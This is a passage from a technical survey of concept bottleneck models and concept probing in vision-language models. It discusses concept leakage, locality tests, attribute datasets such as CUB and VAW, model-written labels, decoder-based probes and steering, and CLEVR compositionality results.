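Studies of bottleneck models nearly always report *concept accuracy*, the share of concept labels predicted correctly, and *class accuracy*, the share of images assigned to the right class. Koh and colleagues trained bottlenecks on CUB in three ways. An independent bottleneck learns to predict the species from the true concept labels, and a sequential one learns to do so from predicted concepts. A joint bottleneck learns concepts and species together, so training can adjust the concept scores to improve species prediction.

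| Model | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network with a linear probe | 17.5% | 9.3% |

Absent attributes outnumber present ones by about nine to one on average, so F1 is more informative than the concept error. F1 was 0.92 for the bottlenecks and 0.77 for the probe. The probe's task was harder because the bottlenecks could adjust the whole network to predict the concepts.

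A bottleneck also lets a person correct a concept and see how the predicted class changes. In the x-ray task, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the severity grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. But corrections slightly increased the error in a joint model whose training gave the concepts very little weight, so good class accuracy does not guarantee that corrections will help.

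On CUB, Koh and colleagues corrected whole groups of concepts at once, such as all wing colours, and the species error fell substantially after they corrected several groups. They describe this result as optimistic because the corrections came from the voted labels. If the model had correctly predicted a buff belly for a female cardinal, the correction would change it to red. That would probably help the model identify the species, but it would make the description of the bird false.

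Corrections can also fail because of how a model stores its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a synthetic task about robots in which one relevant concept is missing from the concept list. Even when the other concepts were corrected perfectly, no concept-based model did better than an ordinary network. One of these models, a probabilistic concept bottleneck model (ProbCBM), replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". When its detector can't recognise a concept, these two vectors are almost identical, so the correction has little effect.

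### Leakage and impurity

*Leakage* is class information in the concept scores that the named concepts do not express. Suppose a model's score for "red belly" is 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another. Both scores mean "yes", but the final layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Impurity* is a similar problem between concepts. The score for "red belly" is impure if it predicts "black wing" better than the true label for "red belly" does.

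Rounding every score to yes or no removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.97, but it does not remove all species information on CUB, because the voted list of attributes is enough to identify the species. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on only the workers' labels to estimate how well the attributes of a single photograph identify its species. The best classifier identified the species of 37.5% of the birds, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

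Models that Saralajew and colleagues trained on both the images and the same labels did much better. A joint bottleneck identified 58% of the birds, and a *concept embedding model* (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector as well as a score, identified 68%. The researchers accept that some of the difference may be legitimate, since an image can show shades that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

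They then fitted a new linear classifier to the concept scores alone, to test whether the scores were enough to explain the predictions. The classifier's accuracy was one point below the model's own for the joint bottleneck, but fifteen points below for the CEM, at 52%. A classifier given the CEM's concept vectors recovered the full 68%, so the missing species information was in the vectors. A person who read only the CEM's concept scores would therefore miss part of the basis for its predictions.

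Saralajew and colleagues also examined how species information gets into the concept scores. They trained models on the voted labels and compared scores based on the whole image with scores that each depended on one small patch. A linear classifier could identify the species of 72% of the birds from the whole-image scores, 43% with patches 33 pixels wide, and 16% with patches 9 pixels wide. Concept accuracy also fell, from 96% to 90% and then 76%. The drop in species accuracy doesn't measure leakage alone, because perfect predictions of the voted labels would identify every species. Joint training gives clearer evidence of leakage, because with 33-pixel patches it raised the share of birds identified from the scores from 43% to 55% while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

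Concept names may contribute very little. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), a bottleneck with labels from another model still classified some images correctly from one or two concepts after its concept names were replaced with random phrases such as "bird pizza".

### Changing an unrelated region

If a model predicts the colour of a bird's tail from the tail, covering the tail should affect the prediction and covering the head should not. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, call this property *locality*. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels from which one can fully predict it, and test models in three ways:

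- An adversarial test searches for changes outside the region that alter the concept score as much as possible.
- A masking test covers either the concept's own region or that of another concept, and measures the average change in the score.
- A comparison test finds images with the same label for a concept and takes the largest difference between their scores.

The synthetic images contain up to eight shapes, each a triangle or a square. Although the shapes are independent of each other and every network predicted all the concepts correctly, the adversarial test changed the scores by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The change was over 0.9 for networks with seven layers. Depth seemed to matter more than the number of parameters or the size of the area that each unit could use. Neither regularisation nor adversarial training solved the problem without reducing accuracy.

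The table shows the average change in a concept's score in the masking test. The COCO concepts are ten kinds of object. The label-free bottleneck uses a concept list from a language model instead of human labels.

| Dataset | Model | Own region covered | Another region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Standard bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Synthetic | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Synthetic | ProbCBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |
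| CUB | Standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On the synthetic images, the standard bottleneck behaved almost exactly as it should. Covering a shape changed that shape's score by 0.5, as expected if the network then had to guess, and covering another shape had little effect. But the adversarial test changed the network's scores by 1.0, the maximum. This test can find pixel patterns that would never occur in a normal image, so the result is better evidence of the network's fragility than of which region it normally uses.

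On CUB, which part was covered made almost no difference. For example, covering a bird's tail left the predicted tail colour unchanged. ProbCBM's scores hardly changed whether the relevant region or another region was covered, so the small changes for other regions are not evidence of locality. On COCO, where no species determines which objects appear, the standard bottleneck depended somewhat more on the relevant region.

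In the comparison test, more varied training data reduced the difference. Training on half of the available concept combinations was enough to reduce it to 0.06 for the eight-shape images and 0.14 for CUB and COCO.

Raman and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why correlated concepts cause trouble. Suppose that s clues from other concepts each predict the concept with a probability of at least 1 − α, and that each clue is present in at least a share β of the images. A predictor that uses only these clues can then have an error no higher than

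α + (1 − β)^s.

With α = 0.05, β = 0.3 and ten clues, the bound on the error is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 8%, even though the predictor never uses the concept's own region. The second term is the chance that no clue is present if the clues occur independently. Bird attributes often occur together, so the actual error could be higher.

Saralajew and colleagues identified the part that their models used instead by taking the 33-pixel patch with the highest score for each concept and checking whether it was close to the correct body part. With voted labels, it was close for 80% of head concepts, 18% of body concepts and 1% of tail concepts. The models were using the head, which is very useful for identifying a species, as a substitute for the rest of the bird. With the workers' labels, the shares were 59%, 46% and 8%. Limiting a score to a small patch therefore does not ensure that the patch is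 the right one, and the choice of labels makes a large difference.

Models may also rely on irrelevant backgrounds. Koh and colleagues cut out the CUB birds and pasted them onto new scenes. Each species had its own type of scene during training, and they shuffled the pairings for the test. The species error was 63% for a standard network and 48% for a joint bottleneck, but the bottleneck's concept error was 7%. Each attribute belongs to several species, so it appeared against several types of scene in training, which made the background a less reliable clue to the attribute than to the species.

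### Explanations that cite absent concepts

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested the explanations of post-hoc bottlenecks, which are added to an existing classifier. The bottleneck projects an image's embedding onto concept vectors for CUB's 112 attributes to get the image's concept values, and the final layer has a weight for each concept-species pair.

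For each concept, their *global importance metric* computes the cosine similarity between the weights for all 200 species and the species' human labels. The ideal value is 1, but many concepts scored far lower, and "black eye" scored −0.63. A negative value doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong, because many different sets of weights can give nearly the same predictions when concepts are strongly correlated. Black eyes are also too common among birds to help much in identifying the species.

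The *existence metric* measures how often the concepts that contribute most to a prediction are present according to the labels. A concept's contribution is its value for the image multiplied by its weight for the predicted species. The top concept was present in 49.3% of test images, and in 55.4% of those where the model identified the species correctly. For the top five concepts, the figures were 41.2% and 45.8%. For one American redstart, the top concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat was black.

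When Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by value alone, the top concept was present in 84.3% of images. The concept vectors were therefore much better at finding attributes than the explanations suggest, and most of the errors arose when the model combined the values with its weights. Some of these errors may be sensible evidence. A concept with a negative value and a negative weight contributes positively, so the absence of a white throat can count in favour of a redstart, but this counts as a mistake under the existence metric. An explanation that listed only "white throat" would still mislead readers, because it would omit that the concept counted because it was absent.

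Aysel and colleagues used the *location metric* to map where each concept vector responded and check whether the strongest part of the map contained the centre of the right body part. They could do this for 89 of the 112 attributes, since others, such as overall size, have no specific location. The strongest twelfth of the top concept's map contained the right point 13.3% of the time, compared with about 8% for a randomly placed point. The strongest half contained it 59.0% of the time, compared with 50% for a random point. The maps were therefore only slightly better than chance at locating the parts.

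### Checks on CLIP with very little data

Some tests of explanations for VLMs use only a small part of CUB. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) learned a matrix that converts CLIP's embeddings into concept scores. They tested the method's accuracy on five datasets, but measured localization only for two concepts on one species, the indigo bunting. The strongest response for "a blue-gray body" fell on the bird in 96.7% of images, compared with 1.7% for "a red face", which the species does not have.

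The masks for this test outline the whole bird, so a vector that represented "bird" or "blue" could also pass, and the test can't show whether a concept such as "blue wing" responds to the wing. About half of the activation for the blue-grey body concept fell outside the bird.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) checks whether a list of concepts suits a dataset by measuring how evenly an encoder's scores are spread over the 100 strongest concepts for an image. A lower value means that a few concepts stand out. For CLIP on CUB, a list of terms from Roman law did slightly better (4.422) than the true bird attributes (4.456). The bird attributes scored best with three other encoders. All the CLIP values are close to 4.605, the value for 100 equal scores, so this measure is weak evidence of whether CLIP's concept scores describe the birds.

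### Species compared with mixed scenes

After the vote, CUB contains at most 200 different lists of attributes, one for each species. Each attribute is then equivalent to a list of as few as ten species. A probe can score well by learning to recognise those species, without using the attribute. Testing on new photographs does not reveal this, because the standard test set contains the same species as the training set.

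Broden's concepts also occur together, as cars and roads do, but no class label determines which objects an image contains. A car may appear in a street in one image and in front of a house in another. Broden has masks for many objects and parts, whereas CUB has only a point for each body part and an outline of the whole bird. But every CUB image is labelled for every attribute and has a class that depends on the attributes, so researchers can use CUB to study how a model gets from concepts to a decision.

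Using the workers' original labels brings back some of the variation within species, along with the workers' mistakes. Testing on species absent from training would prevent a model from recalling their attributes. Generated images can even show a bird with an attribute its species never has, as in the SUB dataset.

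## Large attribute vocabularies and labels written by models

CUB's human labels cover only birds. A test suite for general-purpose VLMs needs hundreds of attributes on thousands of kinds of object, far too many for people to check every attribute on every object. Its builders can leave most labels blank or have a model write them.

### Visual Attributes in the Wild

*Learning to Predict Visual Attributes in the Wild* (Pham, Kafle and colleagues, 2021) presents Visual Attributes in the Wild (VAW), a dataset of 260,895 objects in 72,274 photographs, with 620 attributes for colour, material, shape, size, texture and action. Most labels are left blank. Labelling every attribute on every object would take 162 million judgements, and VAW has 927,679 of them (0.6%), or between three and four per object.

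VAW's photographs come from Visual Genome, an older dataset whose annotators listed only attributes that were present. If a taxi is labelled "yellow" but not "metallic", the annotator may never have considered whether it was metallic. Counting the missing label as "absent" would penalise a method that correctly finds metal on the taxi. VAW therefore marks attributes as present, absent or unknown, and Pham and colleagues score predictions only for attributes marked present or absent. *Vision-language Assisted Attribute Learning* (2023) follows the same rule on a cleaned version with 591 attributes.

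Pham and colleagues collected the explicit "absent" labels in three steps:

1. They started from phrases that pick out particular objects in a photograph, such as "the red car". Objects that a phrase did not pick out got an "absent" label for its attribute. This step gave 21,799 negative labels.
2. They listed every pair of attribute and object type with at least one positive example, and had people label more objects until each pair had at least 50 labels. This added 455,151 negatives.
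3. For attributes seen on few types of object, they looked for related types. If only children had the label "playing", annotators also checked men and women. This added 57,751 negatives.

VAW's labelled cases are not a random sample. About 42% of the labels are positive, although most objects lack most attributes. Most negative labels also pair an object with an attribute it could plausibly have, so a detector can't score well just by learning that dogs are never "parked". Precision on VAW therefore does not predict how many false alarms a detector would raise on ordinary photographs.

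For training, Pham and colleagues counted the blanks as negatives with a very small weight. They also derived another 5.9 million negatives from attributes that exclude each other, such as "clean" and "dirty". The derived labels raised mean average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds, from 65.9 to 67.7.

### A probe made from the model's own decoder

Even in a dataset of this size, the median attribute has only 94 training instances. That is few for training a linear probe on embeddings from Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open VLM, because each embedding has 2,560 dimensions. To get concept vectors from fewer images, *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) uses the part of the VLM that answers questions.

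That part, the language model or *decoder*, is already a classifier. Given the visual tokens and the question "Which word best describes the color of this object?", it computes a final embedding h. Every word t in its vocabulary has a vector w_t, and the model answers with the word for which w_t · h is highest. The path from the visual tokens to h is not linear, but a linear function can approximate it, as a tangent approximates a curve:

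1. Fix the question, and average the visual tokens on the object to get one embedding z. This assumes that the background does not affect the answer and that all tokens on the object count equally.
2. Compute how much each number in h changes when each number in z changes very slightly. These slopes form a matrix J, the *Jacobian*.
3. Average over a few images. With z₀ and b as the averages of z and h, this gives

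   h ≈ b + J(z − z₀).

4. Score each word by

   s_t = w_t · J(z − z₀).

The last step leaves out b, which is the same for every image and would outweigh the evidence from the image itself. In one case, b alone made "blue" about 33 times as likely as "red". When any word may be the answer, de Senneville and colleagues instead use b as a filter, keeping only the 200 words that b makes most likely (5,000 for object names). Without this filter, the readout for a question about colour can be "taxi".

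The concept vector for word t is Jᵀw_t. Suppose the decoder doubles the first number of z and ignores the second, and w_t for "yellow" is (1, 3). The concept vector is then (2, 0). A trained probe might also put weight on the second number if that number helped predict the labels, but this method gives no weight to anything the decoder ignores. The same J works for words that did not occur among the example images.

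De Senneville and colleagues tested the method on VAW with Qwen3-VL-4B. For colours, materials, shapes, activities and object names, they took the four most frequent concepts of each type as "seen" and used 16 example images for each. They also tested 570 attributes separately with yes-or-no questions, using 16 positive and 16 negative examples. The three baselines were a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, a classifier that assigned each object to the concept with the nearest average embedding, and Emb-Lens, which compares visual tokens with the model's word embeddings and needs no examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

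| Concepts | Method | Yes/no attributes | Colour | Material | Shape | Activity | Object name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | Nearest average | 68.0 | 49.4 | 59.9 | 39.9 | 70.3 | 84.0 |
| Seen | Trained probe | 69.6 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 51.9 | 80.3 | 86.8 |
| Seen | Emb-Lens | – | 51.7 | 64.5 | 41.3 | 53.3 | 61.4 |
| Seen | Decoder-as-a-Probe | 73.7 | 72.5 | 78.9 | 65.5 | 84.9 | 78.7 |
| Seen | The VLM's own answer | 83.0 | 90.0 | 89.5 | 74.2 | 90.2 | 82.3 |
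| Unseen | Emb-Lens | – | 25.5 | 39.4 | 24.3 | 24.5 | 10.6 |
| Unseen | Decoder-as-a-Probe | – | 51.2 | 65.8 | 53.9 | 42.3 | 24.3 |
| Unseen | The VLM's own answer | – | 72.1 | 77.4 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 28.5 |

The unseen rows are harder because they have many more possible answers, from 10 materials to 1,313 object names. A trained probe can't be applied to these rows.

On colours, the trained probe scored 17 points lower than Decoder-as-a-Probe, although both used the same embeddings. De Senneville and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on so few examples picks up the most prominent information, which is what the object is. This fits the probe's good result on object names, where it beat the VLM's own answers. A low probe score on a rare VAW attribute may therefore be due to a shortage of examples.

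Computing J requires no labels, but the main experiment used labels to choose the images. With randomly chosen images, accuracy on seen colours, materials, shapes and activities hardly changed. On the yes-or-no attributes, it fell to 66.7%, below the trained probe, because random images rarely show a given attribute. On these attributes, the method beat both baselines in three of the four other VLMs, but in the fourth, Ministral 3 8B, it scored 65.4% and the nearest average scored 66.8%.

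For five attributes, including "laughing" and "black haired", no linear readout exceeded 67% accuracy, although the VLM was correct at least 93% of the time. Hair and faces cover only a few visual tokens, so averaging over the whole person may dilute the information. Other failures came from the wording of the questions. The VLM answered "What state is this in?" as a question about geography, and answers such as "California" carried over to the probe.

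### Steering the model's answer

De Senneville and colleagues also changed the embeddings and observed the answer. To make a yellow taxi "pink", they added a multiple of

δ = Jᵀ(w_pink − w_yellow)

to each visual token on the taxi. At the standard strength, the added vector was as long as the object's average embedding. The test counted a success only if the model's first choice among all words was the target.

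For seen colours, steering succeeded 83.5% of the time with 16 images per concept, while the trained probe's vectors succeeded 26.0% with 16 images and 57.0% with 256. Materials, shapes and activities showed similar gaps. For the yes-or-no attributes, the rates were 89.5% and 38.6%. Steering towards unseen concepts was less reliable, with success rates from 20.7% for object names to 42.3% for materials, but Emb-Lens never exceeded 1.5%.

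The method has an advantage in this test because δ is defined as the direction that, in the linear approximation, most increases the target's score relative to the source's. De Senneville and colleagues reduced this advantage by rewording the question. The colour vectors still worked when the question was in Chinese (83.0%). In selected examples, steering also changed the answers to indirect questions. After they steered a wooden dock towards glass, the model answered that one could see the water through the dock's floor.

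A large enough change to an embedding could disrupt all the information in it, so they also asked the model about unrelated properties. For this comparison, they set each method's strength so that it succeeded 40% of the time. On the yes-or-no attributes, steering with the decoder's vectors changed the model's name for the object in 4.7% of cases, against 16.8% for the trained probe. The gap was much smaller on colours and the other attribute types when the probe had 256 images per concept (8.7% against 10.9%).

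### How a VLM writes concept labels

Concept bottleneck models need a label for every concept on every training image, so VAW's missing labels are a problem for them. Many studies use a model to generate the labels. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes three ways. CLIP can score the similarity between the image and the concept's name, an object detector that accepts text can detect the concept and draw a box around it, or a VLM that generates text can answer a question such as "Is the concept striped present in this image?" These labels then replace human labels in training the bottleneck. Model-written labels are also used outside bottlenecks, for example in *ConceptBasis* (2026), which has a dictionary of 256 concepts.

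Instructions to the labelling model can make its negative labels ambiguous, a problem that VAW avoids. In *ConceptTree* (2026), a study of robotic manipulation, GPT-5.1 labels each image with a list of ones and zeros and is instructed, "If uncertain, output 0". A zero can therefore mean either that the concept is absent or that the picture is unclear.

*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared model-written labels with the human or built-in labels of three datasets. These were Shapes3d, which contains rendered objects with 42 concepts for colour, size and shape; the face dataset CelebA; and CUB with its voted labels. The labelling models were CLIP, the detector Grounding DINO, and a small version of LLaVA that answered yes-or-no questions. All three models used the datasets' own concept names. Each table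 cell shows precision, then recall.

| Labelling model | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The models' worst labels were for the simplest images, which were rendered scenes. Debole and colleagues suspect that these scenes differ too much from the models' training data. Some of the concept names are also hard to apply without knowing the dataset. For example, it has eight sizes, including "slightly big", "big" and "very big", and a single picture doesn't show the boundaries between them.

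LLaVA may have matched the voted labels on CUB so well partly because its prompt began by naming the image's class, which in CUB is the species. It could have relied on what it had learned about that species instead of finding the attribute in the photograph.

Bottlenecks trained on such labels often classified images well despite poor concepts. On CelebA, where the task was to predict the person's gender label, a label-free bottleneck based on CLIP had a higher class F1 than a bottleneck trained on human labels (0.99 against 0.95) but a lower concept score (0.41 against 0.75). Debole and colleagues call the concept score an AUROC, but many of their averages are far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so the ranking of the models is easier to interpret than the values.

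They also measured leakage, by checking whether the predicted concepts contained more information about the class than the true concepts did. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage on CelebA was 0.99 with LLaVA's labels and 0.41 with human labels. The prompt may also have contributed to the higher leakage, because it named the class that the bottleneck later had to predict. On CUB, leakage was lower with LLaVA's labels (0.02) than with human labels (0.10), so model-written labels do not always cause more leakage.

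### CLIP scores when the concept is hidden

CLIP's similarity score requires the fewest resources of the three labelling methods, and a high score is supposed to mean that the concept is in the picture. But CLIP could also give any picture of a fox a high score for "tail", even if the tail isn't visible. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing images of a class where the concept is visible, images of the same class where it isn't, and images of a different class that never has the concept. Besides CUB, the paper used MonumAI, a dataset of architectural styles with concepts such as arches and domes, and ImageNet with added labels for object parts.

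| Dataset | Same class, concept visible | Same class, concept absent | Different class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The first three columns of numbers are average CLIP scores. The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which images without the concept scored higher than images of the same class with it. A score with no information would fail about half the time. CLIP scores differed clearly between classes but barely changed when the concept was missing. For single images, the AUROC within a class was 0.55 on MonumAI, 0.50 on ImageNet and 0.49 on CUB.

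The AUROC of 0.8 for text-derived vectors on RIVAL10 came from a test that mixed ten classes, so recognising an image's class could help predict its attributes, which it cannot do when all the images belong to one class.

The choice of images may explain some of the failure. A part is often missing because the photograph is a close-up, and Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that the images without the concept include many more close-ups, which may raise the scores of that group. Comparing images with similar framing would better test whether CLIP can detect the part.

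Kazmierczak and colleagues tried to correct the scores by giving more weight to attention heads whose maps overlapped with human masks of the concept. The AUROC rose to 0.59 on MonumAI, 0.60 on ImageNet and 0.53 on CUB, which is still too low for reliable labels. Bottlenecks built on the corrected scores lost less than one percentage point of class accuracy, so the difference would hardly have been visible from class accuracy.

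### Three models and the colour red

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, tested an even simpler concept, redness. They took one image of a handwritten digit and made copies with more and more red. For CLIP, they compared each copy's embedding with that of the word "red". They showed the other two models, Moondream2 and Qwen2, pairs of copies side by side, asked which was redder, and took the majority of three answers.

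All three models put many pairs of images in the wrong order, and they often disagreed. With Moondream2 and Qwen2, swapping the left and right images could change which one the model called redder. If a labelling model has this flaw, its labels depend partly on the layout of the prompt.

Moondream2's image encoder still held the information needed to order the images by redness. Barbiero and colleagues sorted a set of reference images by redness and matched each test image to the reference with the closest embedding, which recovered the exact order. The error therefore probably arose when the model turned its embeddings into an answer. The experiment covers only one colour on one digit. A model that misorders similar shades might still label a red car correctly, so the result is stronger evidence against using VLMs to grade how strongly a concept is present than against using them for yes-or-no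 labels.

### When one model's labels grade another model

If a VLM writes the labels for a concept suite, a score on that suite measures agreement with that VLM. Suppose the VLM's labels and the detector under test are each correct on 90% of images. They agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of images if their errors are independent, and on 100% if they make the same errors. A perfect detector would score 90%, below a detector that shares all the VLM's errors.

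Models that share parts, as CLIP and LLaVA do, are likely to share mistakes. The problem is worst when the same CLIP model provides both the labels and the embeddings. Its score for a concept is t · e, where t is the embedding of the concept's name and e is the image embedding scaled to length 1. A linear probe on e with weights t reproduces the score exactly, even if the score for "tail" tracks foxes instead of tails. Debole and colleagues used CLIP for both in their label-free bottleneck on Shapes3d and CelebA.

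People who use model-written labels can reply that the errors are measurable, and that a suite with known errors is better than none. The most direct check is to have people label a sample. If they agree with the model on 90% of 100 images for a concept, the margin of error on that rate is about 6 percentage points. Labelling 100 images for each of 620 attributes would take 62,000 judgements, about a fifteenth of the number of labels in VAW. The sample should include enough images that the model marked "absent", because otherwise the check would find false alarms but few misses.

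Such checks have to cover each kind of concept separately. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of image generators, Qwen3.6-35B judged images that people had also labelled. Its agreement with them was between 0.81 and 0.997 on two colour tasks and a negation task, but 0.63 on whether a reflection had disappeared. On whether a change had affected a concept or its context, the model agreed with individual annotators 49% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 79% of the time. Small differences between methods can also disappear when a model does the labelling. One effect on colour was 7.9 points with the human labels but 2.5 points, and no longer statistically significant, with the model's.

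A second check is to repeat the test with labels from a held-out annotator, a model from a different family that was not used to build the suite or the method under test. If the ranking of methods changes, the original ranking depended on the first model's errors. An unchanged ranking is more credible, but models trained on similar web data may still make the same mistakes.

Researchers can also calibrate the labelling model on classes with known answers, for example by checking that it labels zebras as striped and polar bears as not striped. This would expose failures as large as those on Shapes3d, but would miss a model that recognises the animal and guesses the attribute, as CLIP appears to do based on its scores. The calibration set therefore also needs images of the same class in which the concept is out of view.

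Human labels can correct a model's labels as well as check them. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) used experts to label a small part of a dataset, then spread those labels to the other images with a Gaussian process, which predicts similar labels for nearby embeddings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. With as little as 1% of the data labelled, the concepts were more accurate than those of bottlenecks that relied on a VLM alone, and their probabilities were closer to the true frequencies. This works for training a bottleneck, but the spread labels depend on the VLM's embeddings, so a test of that VLM should use only the images that the experts labelled.

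## Rendered scenes and matched image pairs

To make a rendered image, a program first writes a description of the scene, such as a small red metal cube in front of a large blue rubber sphere, and then computes the image from it. The description supplies every label, so there is no need for an annotator, who might misread the image.

The designer also decides which concepts occur together. CLEVR, a dataset of simple rendered objects that Johnson and colleagues released in 2017, has three shapes (cube, sphere and cylinder), eight colours, two sizes and two materials (metal and rubber), which makes 96 kinds of object. If the program chooses each property at random, about a third of the red objects are cubes, and so are about a third of the objects of other colours. On a balanced test, a probe for "red" that had learned "cube" instead would do no better than guessing. In CUB, by contrast, a probe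 can score well on an attribute by recognising the species that have it.

Visual cues can be related even when the labels are independent. A large red sphere adds more red to the image than a small one, and a metal cube reflects the colours around it. A probe for size might therefore use the amount of colour in the image.

### Eight models on CLEVR

In *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence*, Sheta, Huang and colleagues (2025) present VLM-Lens, a toolkit that extracts embeddings from any layer of 16 open VLMs. To demonstrate it, they tested eight models on CLEVR questions sorted by answer type (colour, material, number, shape, size, or yes/no). One question asks for the colour of a small cylinder made of the same material as the big brown object.

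Sheta and colleagues gave each model an image and a question. They averaged the model's embeddings over all positions, at the middle layer and at the last layer, and trained a classifier to predict the answer from this average. They used 80% of the questions of each type for training and the rest for testing.

The classifier was a two-layer network with 512 hidden units, not a linear probe. Such a network could compute answers that the embedding doesn't encode in a simple form, such as whether two objects match when their colours are encoded separately. A linear probe generally can't do this. High accuracy therefore shows that the embedding contains enough information to determine the answer, but not that the answer is linearly decodable.

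For comparison, they trained a second network of the same kind on randomly shuffled answers. Shuffling removes any connection between input and answer, so the second network should do no better on new questions than guessing from how common each answer is.

The main probes were almost perfect on many question types for Qwen2-VL-7B and MiniCPM-o. For LLaVA-1.5-7B they were only slightly better than the control, although most of the differences were statistically significant. Colour was the easiest property, and the probes significantly outperformed the control on it in every model and at both layers. Material, number and shape were harder, and the best results on them came mostly from the last layer.

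A probe could beat the shuffled-label control by using hints in the question's wording, without any information from the picture, because the average includes the question's embeddings. Repeating the test with a blank image, as Liao and colleagues did for spatial questions, would measure how much the wording contributes. Averaging may also explain part of LLaVA's low score, since a small object covers only a few of the averaged positions.

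Rendering can also combine conflicting concepts in one image. Sheta and colleagues rendered colour words in a different font colour on a background of a third colour, such as "white" in yellow on blue, and compared LLaVA's embeddings of these images with those of photographs for each colour. The background colour had the clearest effect, followed by the colour the word named and then the font colour.

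### Whether concept vectors add up

If the vector for "red cube" is the sum of a vector for "red" and one for "cube", a method can represent combinations it has no examples of. CLEVR is well suited to testing whether vectors add in this way because every colour occurs with every shape.

Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, ran an early version on CLIP. They call concept vectors *compositional* if, for some positive weights a and b,

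v(red cube) = a · v(red) + b · v(cube).

The CLEVR images showed single objects in three colours and three shapes. The average embedding for each colour, shape and combination served as its concept vector. A linear model then predicted whether an image showed a given combination, using only the similarity of the image's embedding to the vectors for single colours and shapes. Its mean average precision on CLEVR was 1.000 according to the paper's results table, though the text gives 0.971. On a part of CUB with three colours and three sizes, it was 0.808. Random vectors scored 0.568 on CLEVR and 0.445 on CUB.

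Methods that find vectors without labels did worse. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which embeddings vary most, scored 0.981 on CLEVR and 0.663 on CUB. Stein and colleagues' method looks for all the values of one attribute together, such as all colours, then removes that part of the embedding and looks for the next attribute. It scored 1.000 on CLEVR but 0.648 on CUB, slightly below PCA.

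A model can pass this test even if its vectors for "red" and "cube" don't sum to its vector for "red cube". Suppose the "red" score is 1 for red objects and 0 for all others, and the "cube" score works the same way for cubes. The two scores then sum to 2 only for images of red cubes, whatever the vector for "red cube" is. The test therefore measures how clean and consistent the separate scores are.

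Stein and colleagues also found that colour vectors were roughly at right angles to shape vectors, while vectors within an attribute were not at right angles to each other. This is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they prove that the same pattern is very likely in a space with many dimensions even if every combination has a random vector. Part of the effect within an attribute is due to arithmetic. If every colour is equally common, subtracting the overall average makes the three colour vectors sum to zero, so they can't all be at right angles to each other.

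Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*. They compared vectors for 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The similarity between two vectors depended on whether their combinations shared a colour or a shape, but hardly on which one. This pattern would arise if each vector were the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, but not if the 36 vectors were unrelated.

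They then tried to change what the models reported. To replace concept A with concept B, they changed every image embedding h to

h′ = h − (h · v_A) v_A + (h · v_A) v_B,

where both concept vectors have length 1. If h is (3, 1), v_A is (1, 0) and v_B is (0, 1), the result is (0, 4), so the whole amount of A has become B. The table shows how often this worked, in per cent.

| Source of the vectors | Photos: Qwen | Photos: InternVL | Photos: Gemma | Shapes: Qwen | Shapes: InternVL | Shapes: Gemma |
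|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 3.7 | 61.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Probe simplified with PCA | 32.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 | 44.2 | 46.8 | 17.9 |
| Average embedding | 84.7 | 88.4 | 95.7 | 78.1 | 35.9 | 75.3 |

For the photographs, the model had to report an object's new colour. For the shapes, it had to report the new combination, stop reporting the old one and keep its report of a third object unchanged. The PCA step keeps only ten dimensions of the 36 probe vectors because, if the colour and shape contributions add together, the six colours and six shapes need five dimensions each.

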